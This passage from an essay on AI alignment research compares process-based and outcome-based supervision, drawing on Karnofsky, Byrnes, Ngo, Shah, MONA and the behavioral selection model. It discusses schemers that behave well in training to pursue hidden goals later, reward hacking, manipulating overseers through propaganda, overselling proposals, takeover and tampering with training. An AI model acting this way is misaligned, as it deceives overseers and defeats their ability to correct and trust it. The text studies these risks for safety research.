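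If Soares is right, changing how training assigns credit won't help much, because the dangerous habits come from learning to do the work. Byrnes mostly agrees with Karnofsky about Alice, but for a reason that gives little support to process-based supervision. He thinks the imitator would be fairly safe because it would plan only in the ways people typically do, and people don't typically plan coups. A model that thinks for hours in its own way and gets rewards for the resulting proposals has less of that protection.

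Karnofsky and Byrnes are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky compares process-based supervision with rewarding outcomes, while Byrnes asks whether process-based supervision is safe enough. Byrnes allows that Karnofsky's comparison may be correct, but concludes from it only that outcome-based supervision is even worse. The comparison is useful to someone who will train a powerful agent either way, but much less useful to someone deciding whether to trust the finished model.

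### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had raised a related doubt in 2020. He argued that an agent trained only on the reward for its next step might still think further ahead. If an overseer's ratings are good enough to guide a long project, they must reflect predictions of where each action will lead, so an agent that plans ahead will be better at choosing actions that get high ratings.

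Ngo supported this with a formula. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. An ordinary reinforcement learner would rank the actions in exactly the same way if its reward were

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Suppose γ is 1, the overseer gives an action 8, and the best action available afterwards would get 5. The reward for the first action is 8 − 5 = 3. When the learner adds the 5 it can expect from then on, the first action is worth 8 again. So the same kinds of thinking could do well under either form of training.

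He also doubted that short-sighted training would prevent manipulation. An agent might, for example, write a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge whether the first paragraph is the start of a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. The overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is influenced by it, and rates the first paragraph higher. An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail would escape the propaganda, but would also struggle to reward other plans that depend on details, such as which bolts a rocket will need months later.

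Rohin Shah, later one of the MONA researchers, agreed that short-sighted training needn't lead to short-sighted thinking. He still defended the training, arguing that small mistakes in approval are much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small mistakes in an outcome reward. If an agent gets a reward for every berry it collects, the best policy might be to take over the world and collect more berries. An overseer who approves of collecting berries would still disapprove if they saw the agent attempt a takeover.

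Shah's argument seems right about what training rewards. Ngo's formula shows that a developer could convert approval into an equivalent outcome reward, but probably nobody would write down that reward in practice. The berry reward is more typical. Ngo also notes that the equivalence can fail if the agent can tamper with its training.

The MONA experiments lend some support to both of them. Short-sighted training prevented multi-step hacks, but the loan hack returned when the overseer completed the task before giving approval, much as the overseer in Ngo's example reads ahead in the novel. The experiments measured agents' behavior in situations like those they had trained in, so they can't show whether an agent had longer-term goals that would appear in other situations.

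### Which goals does training select?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a way to compare the goals a model might have. They start from the idea that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a model lead to behaviour that gets those patterns strengthened. For any goal, we can then ask whether a competent model with that goal would act in ways that help the goal survive training and influence the finished model.

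In their simplest version of training, three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim for reward, or for something closely tied to it, such as keeping their influence over the deployed model.
- *Schemers* have a long-term goal and behave well in training so that they will have the power to pursue it later.
- *Kludges* are combinations of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together earn a high reward.

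A model with the goals its developers intend usually earns slightly less than the highest possible reward, because the reward has flaws that an honest model won't exploit. Training can still produce such a model, since it rarely reaches that maximum.

Process-based supervision weakens the link between getting results and surviving training. In the lidar example, winning discounts would no longer strengthen a drive to win them by bluffing. But Mallen and Shlegeris point out that, in their model, process-based supervision doesn't change how strongly training favours schemers. A schemer does whatever will get it through training, whether that means passing tests or writing proposals that auditors like.

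Karnofsky's claim that dangerous goals are less likely under process-based supervision is therefore convincing for goals that would develop from successful misbehaviour, but not for goals that a model can protect by behaving well.

Foresight approval might even encourage long-term goals. Mallen and Shlegeris describe developers who want a model to speed up AI progress over many years. The developers can't wait that long to measure the result, so they reward steps that seem to contribute to it. The model could end up genuinely wanting to advance AI for the company, because the developers designed the reward to match that aim as closely as they could.

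In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes the kind of goals that motivate scheming more likely, whether developers use long episodes or short ones designed to encourage long-term optimisation. MONA seems to fit the second description when its overseer rates each action by its long-term usefulness. It could therefore make scheming somewhat more likely, even though it prevents multi-step reward hacking.

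Developers could reduce this risk by judging how well a step is done instead of where it leads. The supervisor of Ought's iron review can check whether a trial was randomised without thinking about the future of medicine. But this approach works only after someone has decided which steps the project needs.

Mallen and Shlegeris also discuss influences other than reward, some of which make scheming more likely and some less. A huge number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, so training is more likely to produce one of them. But a schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal, and training may favour models that skip this reasoning. A schemer that does nothing but please auditors for long enough might also lose its original goal through disuse.

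### Telling the goals apart

If step rewards produced a model whose only goal was to do well in its next audit, developers would have some chance of detecting this. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, whereas a model that seeks to keep its influence will refuse, to avoid giving itself away.

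Some researchers consider fitness-seekers more controllable than schemers in one sense, because fitness-seekers will probably keep responding to whatever rewards and penalties apply to them. A model that expects its proposals might be audited has a reason to keep them acceptable. But a refusal on an honest test is hard to interpret, since a well-meaning model and a careful schemer would both refuse.

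In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen stresses that different motivations can produce identical behaviour in training but very different results afterwards. His example is reward hacking, which developers already see. If a model hacks because it has a general desire for reward, a more powerful version might find new and dangerous ways to get it, whereas a model that hacks out of narrow habits is less likely to pursue strategies it has never tried.

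Similarly, a model that oversells its proposals to auditors might have learned a habit limited to that task, or it might be pursuing a broader aim. Reading more of its proposals wouldn't necessarily tell us which.

### Do these arguments apply to language models?

Byrnes warns that his conclusions depend on the kind of AI that developers build. He has in mind a system that learns something like the way a human brain does during its lifetime, in which one part chooses actions, another learns to judge how well things are going, and both use a model of the world to plan. He advises readers who expect something more like AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, to consider forming their own opinions.

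Today's agents look more like AutoGPT. They are language models that use tools, and they learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they received any rewards. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this first stage teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

On this view, a model's goals don't have to form from scratch as it receives rewards. Training on steps would matter partly because of what the rewarded steps suggest about the Assistant character. Rewards for careful, candid proposals should strengthen a careful and candid Assistant. Rewards for slick proposals might bring out a con man, or only a salesman, who probably wouldn't plot against the company. If so, whether auditors reward honest proposals could matter more than whether later results affect the rewards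 for earlier steps.

Mallen and Shlegeris agree that the first stage of training still has a large influence on current models. Many models probably never learn certain hacks that would earn reward because they never happen to try them. But Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of imitation to shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning, which frontier developers appear to be doing. Agents also now reason a lot before they act, and some of that reasoning is unwritten. Byrnes's argument therefore fits the agents of 2026 only loosely, but it is likely to fit their successors better.

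Goals could also change after training. Mallen thinks the most important omission from the behavioral selection model is reflection, which might turn out to be the main source of AI motivations. He also expects motivations to evolve during use as models get better memory, communicate more with other copies of themselves and continue to learn. In May 2026, he thought models were still too unreliable over very long contexts for much of this to happen. Audits that ended with training would miss such changes. Karnofsky's audits could continue while the model is working, but they would still cover only what it proposes.

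Byrnes would prefer to intervene directly on a model's motivations, and he doesn't think process-based supervision makes that easier. Mallen and Shlegeris see the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, with very fine-grained supervision coming close to selecting the thoughts themselves. A model can make a proposal look better to its auditor, but it has much less control over what a tool measures in its internal computations. But such tools may not yet be reliable enough to train against, because training could also favour changes that happen to make their readings wrong.

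A more direct experiment would be to train two copies of the same agent on the same long tasks, one on results and the other on audited proposals, and then give both a tempting but forbidden opportunity unlike any in training. If only the outcome-trained copy took it, that would support Karnofsky's view. If neither did, the result would be harder to interpret, because a scheming model that suspected a test would also leave the opportunity alone.
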